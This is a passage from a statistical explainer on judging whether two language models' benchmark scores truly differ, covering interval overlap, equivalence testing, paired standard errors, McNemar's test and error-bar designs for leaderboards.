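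To show that two models are practically equal, an analyst needs an equivalence test. The analyst first decides how small a difference must be to be unimportant, say less than 2 points in either direction. The null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least 2 points, and the data must provide enough evidence to reject it. At the 5% level, the usual method is to calculate a 90% interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, one for each limit, each at the 5% level.

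For A and B, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points, so their scores do not establish that they are equivalent within 2 points. Even identical scores might not be enough. If two models each scored 72.0% on 1,000 questions, their error bars would coincide, but the 90% interval for the difference would run from −3.3 to +3.3 points. If the scores were independent, the models would need to get identical scores on about 2,700 questions to establish equivalence within 2 points. Because equally accurate models rarely get identical scores, an 80% chance of establishing their equivalence would require about 8,600 questions.

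Many comparisons therefore establish neither a difference nor equivalence. Cumming mentions a method by Tryon that has a separate category for this outcome, "statistical indeterminacy". Leaderboards that give tied ranks have no such category, so they show models as equal when their order is unknown.

A significant difference may also be too small to matter. Radean points out that even when two intervals do not overlap, the true difference may be smaller than a researcher considers important. Model C, which scored 66.0% on the same 1,000 questions, has an interval well below A's. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for A's lead over C runs from 4.0 to 12.0 points, so a reader who cares only about leads of more than 5 points could not be sure that A has one.

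Some journal editors now want authors to stop using significance thresholds. Fisher's November 2026 editorial, *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, lists as a common error the belief that overlapping intervals mean no difference. Fisher asks authors to report the size of an effect and its uncertainty, and to describe the strength of the evidence without applying a threshold.

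This advice suits A and B because their result is close to the 5% cut-off. If A had answered 739 questions correctly instead of 740, the p-value would have been 0.052, and one question is a poor reason to change the verdict from a lead to a tie. It is more informative to report that A leads by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 7.9 if the scores are independent.

### Is a strict rule better for quick reading?

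The main defence of the overlap rule is that it is quick and that, if the intervals are valid, a reader can trust it when it finds a difference. *Short- and medium-term cost effects of non-indicated thyroid diagnostics*, a study of German health insurance claims, uses the rule carefully. It charts the average costs of two groups of patients over 20 quarters, with a 95% interval on each bar, and looks for quarters in which the intervals do not overlap. It explains that this check is more conservative than a t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages, and gives the t-test results in an appendix. The rule's strictness also offers some protection against false positives when readers compare many pairs on the same chart.

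Schenker and Gentleman acknowledge that the rule is simple and convenient but conclude that analysts should not use it for formal tests unless they know its weaknesses and lack the information for a better method. Payton and colleagues likewise discuss using intervals this way where no standard test exists. Their example comes from insect research, where scientists compare the doses that produce a given effect in separate experiments.

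Benchmark scores rarely meet that condition, because a clearly labelled chart of 95% intervals already shows everything needed for the unpaired z-test. A reader can measure the distance from each score to the end of its error bar, square the two distances, add the squares and take the square root. For A and B, the distances are 2.7 and 2.8 points, and the result is 3.9 points. If the gap between the scores is larger than this, the difference is significant at the 5% level, provided that the scores are independent and the samples are large.

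As a better visual rule, Cumming suggests that two independent scores differ at about the 5% level if their 95% intervals overlap by no more than half the average arm, where an arm is the distance from a score to one end of its interval. The rule is accurate enough for proportions when neither of the overlapping arms is more than about twice as long as the other. It is slightly strict, since with equal standard errors an overlap of half an arm gives a p-value of 0.038, and the p-value reaches 0.05 only at an overlap of 0.59 arms.

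A and B happen to fall between these limits. Their intervals overlap by 1.6 points, or 0.56 of the average arm, so Cumming's rule also fails to find the difference. But the rule is nearly as quick to apply as checking for any overlap, and if A's true lead were 4 points, it would detect the difference about 47% of the time, compared with 51% for the z-test and 22% for the overlap rule.

The case for the overlap rule is stronger if a false positive would do much more harm than a missed difference, for instance if a company would have to rebuild a product to switch models. Even then, the company would do better to choose a significance level deliberately. The overlap rule's level depends on the ratio of the standard errors, which is unrelated to the harm a mistake would do. The level is about 0.6% when the standard errors are equal and more than 3% when one is ten times the other. A z-test at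 the 1% level would require a gap of 5.2 points between A and B, and its false positive rate would be the same for every pair of models.

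## What changes when both models answer the same questions

The z-test in the previous section treats the scores of A and B as independent, but both models answered the same 1,000 questions. If the sample happened to contain many easy questions, it probably raised both scores, and this shared error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The 4-point gap is therefore more precise than the two error bars suggest.

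### Why the scores are correlated

Wang uses exams as an example. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same 10 points are stronger evidence that the second model is better.

How much stronger depends on whether the models tend to miss the same questions. The four counts show that A and B often do.

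| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 618 | 122 | 740 |
| A wrong | 82 | 178 | 260 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If A's successes had nothing to do with B's, both models would be right on about 74% × 70% = 51.8% of the questions, or 518. They were both right on 618, which is 100 more. The score correlation, written ρ (rho), expresses this excess on a scale from −1 to 1. It divides the excess, as a share of all questions, by the product of the standard deviations of the two models' marks:

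ρ = (0.618 − 0.74 × 0.70) / √(0.74 × 0.26 × 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.100 / 0.201 = 0.50

A correlation of 0 would mean that knowing A's result on a question doesn't help predict B's, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the two models answered exactly the same questions correctly.

Two models' scores on the same questions should be positively correlated. Wang plotted many models' results on individual questions and found that models with similar overall scores also did similarly question by question, probably because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Miller expects some correlation even between unrelated models, since they will partly agree on which questions are easy. The correlation is seldom close to 1, because each model's answers can vary randomly from run to run, independently of the other model's.

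### The paired standard error

A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The difference is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Its average is (122 − 82) / 1,000 = 0.04, the 4-point gap. Its variance is the average of the squared differences minus the square of the average, or 0.204 − 0.0016 = 0.2024. The standard error of the gap is √(0.2024 / 1,000) = 0.0142, or 1.42 points.

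An analyst who knows the two standard errors and ρ can get the same figure without the question-by-question results. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is ρ times the product of the standard deviations. Dividing by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the paired standard error:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

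For A and B, the standard error of the difference is √(1.39² + 1.45² − 2 × 0.50 × 1.39 × 1.45) = 1.42 points. If ρ were 0, the last term would disappear, leaving the formula for independent scores, which gave 2.01 points. A negative ρ would make the standard error larger than 2.01 points.

| | Treating the scores as independent | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 2.01 points | 1.42 points |
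| Smallest significant gap | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| z | 1.99 | 2.81 |
| p-value | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 0.1 to 7.9 points | 1.2 to 6.8 points |

The evidence that A is better is now fairly strong. One fewer correct answer from A would have pushed the p-value above 0.05 in the unpaired z-test, but would raise it to only about 0.006 in the paired test.

Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no new questions or answers. It only requires keeping the results for each question and comparing them.

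### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong answers, the classic paired test is one that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 796 questions on which A and B had the same result and looks only at the 204 on which they differed. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour B as A, like the toss of a fair coin. A would then win about 102 of the 204, with a standard deviation of about 7. In fact A won 122. The test statistic is

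z = (122 − 82) / √(122 + 82) = 40 / 14.3 = 2.80

and the p-value is 0.005. The result is a hair below the paired z of 2.81 because McNemar's test calculates the variance as if the models were equal, whereas the paired standard error uses the observed gap.

An exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal approximation, and gives a p-value of about 0.006 here. Wang calls it the sign test and shows that it agrees closely with the paired standard error and with a bootstrap that redraws whole questions, keeping both models' results on each question together.

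In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared five versions of the paired test on simulated results for 500 questions. All five had false positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. The exact version and one with a correction for small counts were slightly cautious, with a typical power of 76%, compared with 79% for the other three.

The choice between the ordinary and exact McNemar tests matters only when a result is close to the cut-off. Kotawala gives an example from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models pick the most sensible ending to a short description. Google's Gemma-7B beat Meta's Llama-3-8B by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test 0.054, so only the first is significant at the 5% level. An unpaired z-test on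 the same scores gives 0.40, so ignoring the pairing changes the p-value far more than the choice of paired test does.

### What overlap means when scores are correlated

The overlap rule uses SE_A + SE_B whether or not the scores are correlated. Wright and colleagues show that if two valid intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at any correlation. This is because ρ cannot be lower than −1, so the paired standard error cannot exceed √(SE_A² + SE_B² + 2 × SE_A × SE_B), which equals SE_A + SE_B. The overlap rule and the paired test agree completely only at ρ = −1, where one model is right exactly when the other is wrong.

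The other half of the rule, that overlapping intervals mean no significant difference, gets worse as the correlation rises. Wright and colleagues return to their commuting times for Colorado and Michigan, whose 90% intervals overlapped, and suppose the two estimates had a correlation of 0.7. The chart would look the same because each state's interval stays the same. But the interval for the difference shrinks from 0.05–0.75 to 0.17–0.63 minutes, further from zero. It would include zero only if the correlation were below about −0.34.

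For two scores with equal standard errors, 95% intervals that just touch correspond to

z = 1.96 × √(2 / (1 − ρ))

The next table gives the p-value at several correlations. The last column compares the gap that the overlap rule requires with the gap that the paired test requires.

| Correlation ρ | z when intervals touch | p-value | Gap required by the overlap rule, relative to the paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
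| 0 | 2.77 | 0.006 | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 | 3.31 | 0.0009 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.92 | 0.00009 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5.06 | 0.0000004 | 2.6 times |

At a correlation of 0.5, a reader who requires a gap between the error bars before calling the scores different is using a significance level of about 1 in 11,000 instead of 1 in 20. At 0.7, the level is about 1 in 2.4 million. Nobody would deliberately choose a level this strict to compare two chatbots, but readers can't tell from the chart that they are using one.

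The unpaired z-test also becomes too strict. At ρ = 0.5, its false positive rate falls to about 0.6%, the same rate the overlap rule has for independent scores. If the correlation were negative, the unpaired test would be too lenient, but the overlap rule would not.

This again reduces power. The table below shows how often each method would find a difference, assuming 1,000 questions and the paired standard error of 1.42 points.

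| True gap | Paired test | Unpaired z-test | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 2 points | 29% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 4 points | 80% | 52% | 14% |
| 6 points | 99% | 93% | 62% |
| 8 points | over 99% | over 99% | 96% |

If A is truly 4 points better, the paired test will probably detect the difference, but the overlap rule probably won't. The overlap rule detects it less often than it did with independent scores, where the rate was 22%. Its threshold is still 5.6 points, but the observed gap now stays closer to the true 4 points, so it reaches 5.6 less often. When the true gap is above the threshold, correlation makes the rule slightly more likely to detect it.

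The paired test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true 4-point gap with 80% power, while the overlap rule needs about 2,850 at the same correlation.

Overlap is also even weaker evidence that two models are equally accurate when both answer the same questions. The intervals are about 1.2 times as likely to overlap if A and B are equally accurate as if A is 4 points better, compared with 1.3 times for independent scores.

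### How correlated real models are

All of this depends on ρ, and the worked example's value of 0.50 is typical. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that, for most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models is close to the variance of one model's marks. If the two models have equal variances, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of either one, so Wang's finding means that ρ is close to 0.5. Wang's plots leave out pairs whose scores are more than five standard errors apart, so the finding applies to models with fairly similar scores, which are the ones worth testing.

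Wang also offers a simple model that would explain the number. Suppose each question has its own probability u of a correct answer, the same for both models, and that each model answers independently given u. Most questions are either easy, with u near 1, or hard, with u near 0. Wang describes u with a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the models' overall accuracy, and finds that it fits real results well. The variance of u under this distribution is p(1 − p)/2. The two models share only u, so this is also the covariance of their marks. Each model's marks have variance p(1 − p), so the correlation is exactly one half at every accuracy.

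There are exceptions. On multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, models that score little better than chance are mostly guessing, and Wang finds that their results look closer to independent. By contrast, two systems that reuse the same underlying answers can be much more alike than the statistical model predicts.

The difference matters most for small benchmarks. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, must differ by 11 points under the unpaired test and by 8 under the paired test. Wang criticises Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models on these grounds. The report gives intervals of about ± 7 points on HumanEval, and many of its comparisons fall short of the roughly 10-point gap needed when readers treat the scores as independent.

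Kotawala's results suggest a similar correlation. The data come from five small open models from Google, Meta and Mistral, which answered four benchmarks on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. That gives 10 pairs of models per benchmark and 40 in all. For each pair, Kotawala calculated how many questions a test would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, first treating the scores as independent and then pairing them by question. The unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. This ratio ranged from 1.60 to 2.75 for the middle half of the pairs and from 1.33 to 5.39 across all of them.

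In theory, the saving is about 1 / (1 − ρ) for models with similar scores, and Kotawala's pairs follow this closely. A factor of 2.15 corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.53, and the smallest and largest factors correspond to about 0.25 and 0.81. Each model appears in 16 of the 40 pairs, so the data are less varied than 40 unrelated pairs would be. Still, two quite different collections of results both centre on a correlation of about one half, which is reassuring.

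Miller's sample-size formula accounts for the pairing because its variance term includes the covariance between the models. The example that required 969 questions used a variance of 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one third. At the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, the variance should be 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 730. Both question counts assume that the tester knows each model's probability of answering correctly.

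### The same gap, different evidence

Kotawala also compared adjacent models in the top ten on the leaderboard's version of MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The correlations range from 0.45 to 0.99. In six of the nine adjacent pairs, the 95% intervals from the scores overlap, so a reader who follows the overlap rule would call all six ties. The table shows these pairs, with the unpaired p-value from the scores and the McNemar p-value from Kotawala's counts.

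| Higher and lower model | Gap in points | Only higher right, only lower right | ρ | Unpaired p | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calme-3.2-78b, calme-3.1-78b | 1.18 | 253, 111 | 0.92 | 0.04 | below 0.000001 |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo, calme-2.4-rys-78b | 0.10 | 32, 20 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Arcee-Blitz, Homer-Qwen2.5-72B | 0.08 | 1,449, 1,439 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Homer-Qwen2.5-72B, ultiima-72B-v1.5 | 0.91 | 352, 242 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.000006 |
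| ultiima-72B-v1.5, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 787, 684 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, QwentileSwap | 0.22 | 1,227, 1,200 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Three of the six supposed ties are significant differences, and the unpaired z-test would have missed two of them. All these p-values treat the questions as unrelated, so if some questions are related, the evidence can be weaker than the p-values suggest. The other three pairs still show no significant difference after pairing. For example, Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B disagreed on 2,888 questions, and each was right on about half of them.

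A smaller lead can also be stronger evidence of a difference than a larger one. Higher up the same ranking, Reflection-70B led Arcee-Blitz by 1.88 points, and their intervals did not overlap. Homer-Qwen2.5-72B led ultiima-72B-v1.5 by only half as much, and their intervals overlapped heavily, yet this lead has the smaller p-value, 0.000006 against 0.00005. Homer and ultiima disagreed on only 594 questions, while Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz had a correlation of 0.45 and disagreed on 3,134, so Reflection-70B's lead could more easily have come from luck.

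### A study that rejected interval comparison

Some researchers already avoid comparing intervals for this reason. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested how well language models and people could predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The 23 competitors were 19 model versions, three MBA-trained investors, and a crowd of 346 managers whose judgements the researchers combined into one ranking. Each competitor's score was the rank correlation between its predicted order and the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random guessing.

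All the competitors ranked the same projects, so a project that surprised everyone lowered many scores at once. Csaszar and colleagues warn that comparing separate confidence intervals can mislead in this situation. They instead used a paired bootstrap, in which they randomly redrew the projects 10,000 times, calculated both competitors' scores on each redraw, and recorded the difference. This gave them a confidence interval for the difference.

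The method found a significant difference in 96 of the 253 possible pairs at the 10% significance level. The count would be lower at the usual 5%. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best investor scored 0.45, a difference with a p-value of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 differed by 0.03, with a p-value of 0.69.

Their warning applies mainly to intervals that overlap, since a gap between two valid intervals would still have been sound evidence of a difference. The study is a useful example for scores that are not simple percentages. McNemar's test needs right-or-wrong answers, but a paired bootstrap works for almost any score that an analyst can recalculate on a new draw of questions. However, 30 projects is a small sample for a bootstrap.

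### When only the scores are published

Readers often have two scores and two error bars but no results for individual questions, so they cannot calculate ρ. The two scores still limit its range, and Kotawala gives the formulas. For scores of 74% and 70%, ρ must lie between −0.39 and 0.91.

At the top end, A gets every question right that B does, plus 40 more, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of less than one in a billion. At the bottom end, the models' correct answers overlap as little as possible. A alone is right on 300 questions and B alone on 260, which gives a p-value of 0.09. The same pair of scores could therefore be overwhelming evidence of a difference or a non-significant result. The bottom end is hardly realistic, though, if roughly the same questions are difficult for both models.

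If the correlation is zero or positive, as it nearly always seems to be, the unpaired z-test is a safe fallback. Any difference that is significant in the unpaired test would also be significant in a paired test. The unpaired test will miss some real differences, but fewer than the overlap rule would.

Wang suggests a bolder shortcut, using the standard error of one score as the standard error of the difference. A gap is then significant at about the 5% level if it is larger than one arm (half the length) of a 95% error bar. The 4-point gap between A and B is clearly larger than one arm of either model's bar. The shortcut is almost exact here because ρ is very close to 0.5.

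The shortcut is riskier when the correlation is lower. Its false positive rate would be about 11% at ρ = 0.25, the lowest value that Kotawala's 40 pairs imply, and about 17% for models that are mostly guessing, where the correlation is near zero. A careful reader could use the unpaired test to claim a difference and the shortcut to decide which apparent ties deserve a closer look.

A better solution is for the people who publish the scores to report, for each pair of models, the gap, its paired standard error and the score correlation, as Miller asks. For example, suppose two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, each have a standard error of 0.7 points on MATH, and their 95% intervals overlap. With a correlation of 0.50, the standard error of the 2.5-point gap between them is also 0.7 points, so Galleon's lead is significant.

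Publishing every model's result on every question would be even more useful, because outsiders could then compare any two models. Several leading benchmarks already do this, and Wang's and Kotawala's analyses both depended on such data. Wang would like leaderboard maintainers to run the paired comparison themselves for every pair of models.

### When the models answered different questions

To save money, testers sometimes run a model on a random part of a large benchmark. If two models answered separate random samples with no questions in common, their scores are independent and the unpaired z-test is correct. Miller notes that the test also applies when developers separately report scores from different random subsets.

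If the samples partly coincide, the scores share only part of their luck. Suppose that the models answered n_A and n_B questions, and that m of these were the same. The correlation to use in the formula for the paired standard error is then

ρ × m / √(n_A × n_B)

where ρ is the correlation on the shared questions. If A and B had each answered 1,000 questions but only 500 of them were the same, the correlation between their scores would be about 0.25 instead of 0.50, and the standard error of the gap would be about 1.74 points. An analyst could also discard everything except the 500 shared questions and run an ordinary paired test. That would be simpler, but the standard error would rise to 2.01 points, no better than keeping all the answers and ignoring the pairing.

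These calculations assume that chance alone decided which questions each model answered. If a developer leaves out the questions on which its model ran out of time, the remaining questions are probably easier for that model, and a smaller standard error would make a biased gap look more certain. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models completed removes the most obvious unfairness. Kotawala did this with four commercial models on a random sample of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, leaving out every question on which any of the four returned an error, and 1,350 questions remained. The paired test was still possible because all four models faced the same questions, but its result applies to questions that all four could complete, which may not be typical of the benchmark.

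## Intervals drawn so that overlap agrees with a test

If readers will check for overlap anyway, the person drawing the chart can shorten the bars until that check gives the same result as a proper test. The chart still needs only one bar per model, but the bars are no longer 95% intervals, and one length may not suit every pair of models.

### The 83% interval

Suppose that each bar extends c standard errors on either side of the score. Two bars then separate when the gap between the scores is larger than c × (SE_A + SE_B), which matches the threshold of the unpaired z-test if

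c = 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²) / (SE_A + SE_B)

With equal standard errors, c is 1.96 / √2, or 1.39. An interval of that length has a confidence level of 83.4%.

For A and B, c is also 1.39. A's bar runs from 72.1% to 75.9% and B's from 68.0% to 72.0%. The gap between them is less than 0.1 points, which is consistent with the p-value of 0.046. Model C scores another 4 points below B, but its bar reaches 68.1% and just overlaps B's, because the p-value for that pair is 0.055. The shorter bars give the same results as the test, so they also depend on its arbitrary cut-off.

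Many researchers round the level up to 84%. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, tested this figure for ecologists, whose software often gives an interval for the number or density of species but no test. They drew two samples from the same population, calculated intervals at every level from 75% to 95%, and checked which ones overlapped. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 48 log-normal populations, which have a longer tail on the right. To match a 5% test, the intervals should overlap in 95% of trials. In a typical population, the 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of trials, the 84% intervals in 95.4% and the 83% intervals in 94.9%.

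The 83% intervals came closer to the target there, but MacGregor-Fors and Payton chose 84%, apparently because it was the lowest level that kept false positives at or below 5%. In a longer table of 24 populations, they chose 84% for 17 of them, 83% for six and 85% for one. The populations in their tables are barely skewed, with standard deviations of at most about 6% of the average, so the simulations are little help in judging the lopsided intervals around scores near 0% or 100%.

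They also mistakenly tell readers to multiply the standard error by 1.372 to get an 84% interval. That multiplier gives an 83% interval, and 84% needs 1.405. The mistake has little effect, because with equal standard errors the false positive rate is 5.2% with 1.372 and 4.7% with 1.405.

### One length for several models

When standard errors differ, each pair of models needs its own c. Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, dealt with this problem for charts of school performance, whose readers choose for themselves which schools to compare. Their method uses the same c for every bar and sets it so that the false positive rate averages 5% across all pairs. For models i and j, the rate is

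2 × [1 − Φ( c × (SE_i + SE_j) / √(SE_i² + SE_j²) )]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The analyst averages this rate over the pairs and adjusts c until the average is right. A good first guess is 1.96 divided by the average of the fraction inside the brackets.

Wright and colleagues apply the method to commuting times in Arizona, Colorado and Wyoming, which have standard errors of 0.15, 0.19 and 0.50 minutes. The fraction is 1.40 for Arizona and Colorado, 1.29 for Colorado and Wyoming, and 1.25 for Arizona and Wyoming, an average of 1.31. For a 10% test, they divide 1.645 by 1.31 and get a c of 1.25, which gives 79% intervals. The false positive rates for the three pairs, in the same order, are then 8.0%, 10.7% and 11.9%. Their average is 10.2%, close enough to 10% that c needs no further adjustment.

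An average can hide large errors for particular pairs. Miratrix, in *Calibrating error bars to ease group comparisons*, calculates that c rises from 1.39 when the standard errors are equal to 1.64 when one is about 4.4 times the other. Bars of 1.39 standard errors would give the unequal pair a false positive rate of nearly 10%. Miratrix finds the adjustment fussy and wonders whether 80% intervals are good enough. Their false positive rate is about 7% when the standard errors are equal.

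When every model answers the same number of benchmark questions, models with similar scores have similar standard errors, so unequal interval lengths are a minor problem compared with correlation.

### Keeping the 95% bars

Cumming objects to bars with unusual confidence levels because readers will probably mistake them for 95% intervals and think each score is more precise than it is. But Corotto argues in *Comparative Confidence Intervals* that researchers who compare averages should plot such bars alongside the conventional ones or instead of them.

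Cumming prefers to keep the familiar bars and teach people how much overlap to allow. The half-arm rule follows from the same algebra as the 83% interval. With equal standard errors, two scores differ significantly if they are at least √2 arm lengths apart. The two arms that face each other have a combined length of 2, so they can overlap by up to 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59 arm lengths, which Cumming rounds down to half. Similar rules exist for other p-values and other kinds of error bar.

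| Bars on the chart | Position of the two bars | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals | Overlap by one arm | 0.2 |
| 95% intervals | Overlap by half an arm | 0.05 |
| 95% intervals | Just touch | 0.01 |
| 95% intervals | Half an arm apart | 0.001 |
| 90% intervals | Overlap by a quarter of an arm | 0.05 |
| One standard error | One standard error apart | 0.05 |

All of these require independent scores, and the longer arm should be no more than about twice as long as the shorter. For averages, each sample also needs at least 10 observations. For percentages, an overlap of half an arm gave a p-value between 0.035 and 0.05 in the great majority of the cases Cumming checked.

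Two-tiered bars show both lengths on one chart. The full line shows the ordinary interval, and short cross-bars or a thicker segment mark the part to check for overlap. Wright and colleagues draw such a chart for the 50 US states and Washington, DC, with 90% intervals outside and 77% intervals inside. The intervals for Colorado and Delaware overlap on the outer tier but not on the inner one, so a reader can see how precise each estimate is and that the two differ. Baguley (2011), in *Calculating and graphing within-subject confidence intervals for ANOVA*, recommends the same design for repeated measurements of the same people, where the inner tier has to allow for correlation between the measurements.

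### Bars for correlated scores

When models answer the same questions, the right test uses the paired standard error, so the matching length is

c = 1.96 × SE_paired / (SE_A + SE_B)

With equal standard errors, this simplifies to c = 1.96 × √((1 − ρ) / 2). *Confidence intervals for dependent data* (Afshartous and Preston, 2010) extends Goldstein and Healy's method to correlated estimates. Baguley shows that with 30 participants, the multiplier falls from 1.45 without correlation to 1.21 at a correlation of 0.30 and 0.72 at 0.75. The uncorrelated value is slightly above 1.39 because the sample is small.

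The next table gives the large-sample values from the formula. The last column shows the effect of using bars of one standard error whatever the correlation.

| Correlation ρ | Matching bar, in standard errors | Confidence level of that bar | False positive rate with one-standard-error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 83% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 77% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 67% | 4.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 51% | 0.5% |
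| 0.9 | 0.44 | 34% | 0.001% |

At the typical correlation of 0.5, the matching bar extends almost exactly one standard error on each side. Readers often mistake one-standard-error bars for 95% intervals, but at this correlation, checking whether they overlap is nearly the right way to judge which of two models is better. This conclusion comes from the formula, not from a study of how people read benchmark charts. If it applies to the chart that Arawjo criticised, GPT-5.5's lead may have been as clear as the short bars made it look.

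For A and B, the formula gives a c of 0.98.

| Length of bar | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors (ordinary 95% interval) | 71.3% to 76.7% | 67.2% to 72.8% | Overlap by 1.6 points |
| 1.39 standard errors (matches the unpaired test) | 72.1% to 75.9% | 68.0% to 72.0% | Less than 0.1 points apart |
| 0.98 standard errors (matches the paired test) | 72.6% to 75.4% | 68.6% to 71.4% | 1.2 points apart |

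Judging by the gaps and p-values for Kotawala's nine pairs of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, one-standard-error bars would agree with McNemar's test on eight pairs, and 95% intervals on only six. The one-standard-error bars for ultiima-72B-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, whose correlation is 0.75, overlap even though McNemar's test finds a difference.

Bars this short are a poor guide to any single score. A reader who wants to know how well A would do on the wider question population also needs the 95% interval, which is a good reason to use two tiers.

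Readers of ordinary 95% bars can make the same correction by eye. At a correlation of 0.5, the bars can overlap by a whole arm, instead of 0.59 arms, before the difference stops being significant. Two models' scores therefore differ significantly if each lies outside the other's interval, which amounts to the shortcut Wang suggests.

### Why one bar per model can fail

Wang argues that a leaderboard cannot, in general, rely on one error bar per model. If model B and a close variant, B′, give nearly the same answers, while model A's answers are very different, the difference in score between B and B′ has a much smaller standard error than the difference between A and either of them. B's bar would therefore have to be shorter for the comparison with B′ than for the comparison with A.

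With only three models, overlap can be made to agree with the test by giving A a long interval and both versions of B short ones. No choice of lengths works for two pairs of near-copies. Let A, A′, B and B′ each have a standard error of 1.4 points, with a correlation of 0.9 between near-copies and 0.5 otherwise. A gap between near-copies is significant above about 1.2 points, so the arms (half-lengths) of A and A′ must add up to 1.2, as must those of B and B′. All four arms must therefore total 2.5 points (totals are rounded after adding). But the gaps between A and B and between A′ and B′ are significant only above 2.7 points, which requires the same four arms to total 5.5 points.

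The same obstacle arises in emmeans, a package for the statistical language R. It can draw an arrow on each side of an estimate, with lengths that are meant to make two arrows overlap only when the difference is not significant. emmeans' *Explanations supplement* tests this on six averages in two groups of three, with correlation only inside each group. The arrows work at a correlation of 0.3. At 0.6 the software warns that the arrows give the wrong result for a comparison, and at 0.8 it stops because some arrows would need a negative length. Drawing a separate chart for each group solves the problem, but readers can then no longer compare averages across groups.

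How often this matters for AI models depends on how much the correlations between their scores vary. Wang's measurements imply a correlation near 0.5 on most benchmarks, so bars of about one standard error would work for most comparisons between models with similar scores. The exceptions are likely to be models with a common origin. In Kotawala's list, the bar length that matches the test falls from 1.03 standard errors at a correlation of 0.45 to 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99.

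Armstrong and Poirier offer a way to find such exceptions. Their method first runs the proper test (for benchmarks, this would be the paired test) on every pair. It then searches for the confidence level at which overlap agrees with as many of the test results as possible, and identifies the pairs that still disagree so that they can be marked on the chart. In the scholarship experiment, 95% intervals gave seven wrong answers out of 30, while any level from 81.7% to 86.3% gets all 30 right. Because the method fits the intervals to known results, it guarantees nothing about new data, but a published chart only has to show the known results correctly.

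### Plotting the differences instead

Sometimes one model matters more than the rest, such as the current leader or the model a company already uses. Wright and colleagues describe "comparison intervals" for this case. The reference model keeps its ordinary 95% interval, and every other model gets a bar whose arm is

1.96 × (SE of the difference − SE of the reference model)

If A is the reference and the scores are independent, B's arm is 1.2 points. B's bar ends at 71.2% and A's interval starts at 71.3%, so they don't overlap, which agrees with the unpaired test. B's bar can be compared only with A's interval, and Wright and colleagues hesitate to recommend the design for general audiences because people may assume all the bars are confidence intervals.

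Comparison intervals also work poorly for benchmarks. With the paired standard error, B's arm shrinks to 0.07 points and would look like a dot. When the standard errors are equal and the correlation is above 0.5, the formula gives a negative length, so the interval cannot be drawn.

A plot of differences avoids this problem. It shows each model's lead or deficit relative to the reference model, with the 95% interval for that difference. The two models' scores can have any correlation, because each interval belongs to one pair and can have its own length. The plot doesn't show the reference model's own score or how precise that score is.

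*Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (Bestgen, 2022) plots all ten pairwise differences among five systems that classify opinions in laptop reviews, with confidence intervals from a paired bootstrap. BERT-SPC beats MemNet by almost 5 points, but the interval runs from 1.3 to about 8 points. Bestgen concludes that the improvement may be substantial but deserves a test on more data. The longest of the ten intervals is only 25% longer than the shortest, so a single bar length would have worked tolerably well for these systems.

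However, the number of differences grows quickly with the number of models. Five models have 10 pairs, and the 39 models in MÖVE have 741. Baguley warns that even with a handful of averages, plotting every difference can hide patterns, such as a steady rise, that are obvious when each average is plotted as its own point. A leaderboard could reasonably show two-tiered bars for all its models, plot only the differences from the leader, and put the paired results for the other pairs in a searchable table.

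## When the questions are few, related or not a random sample

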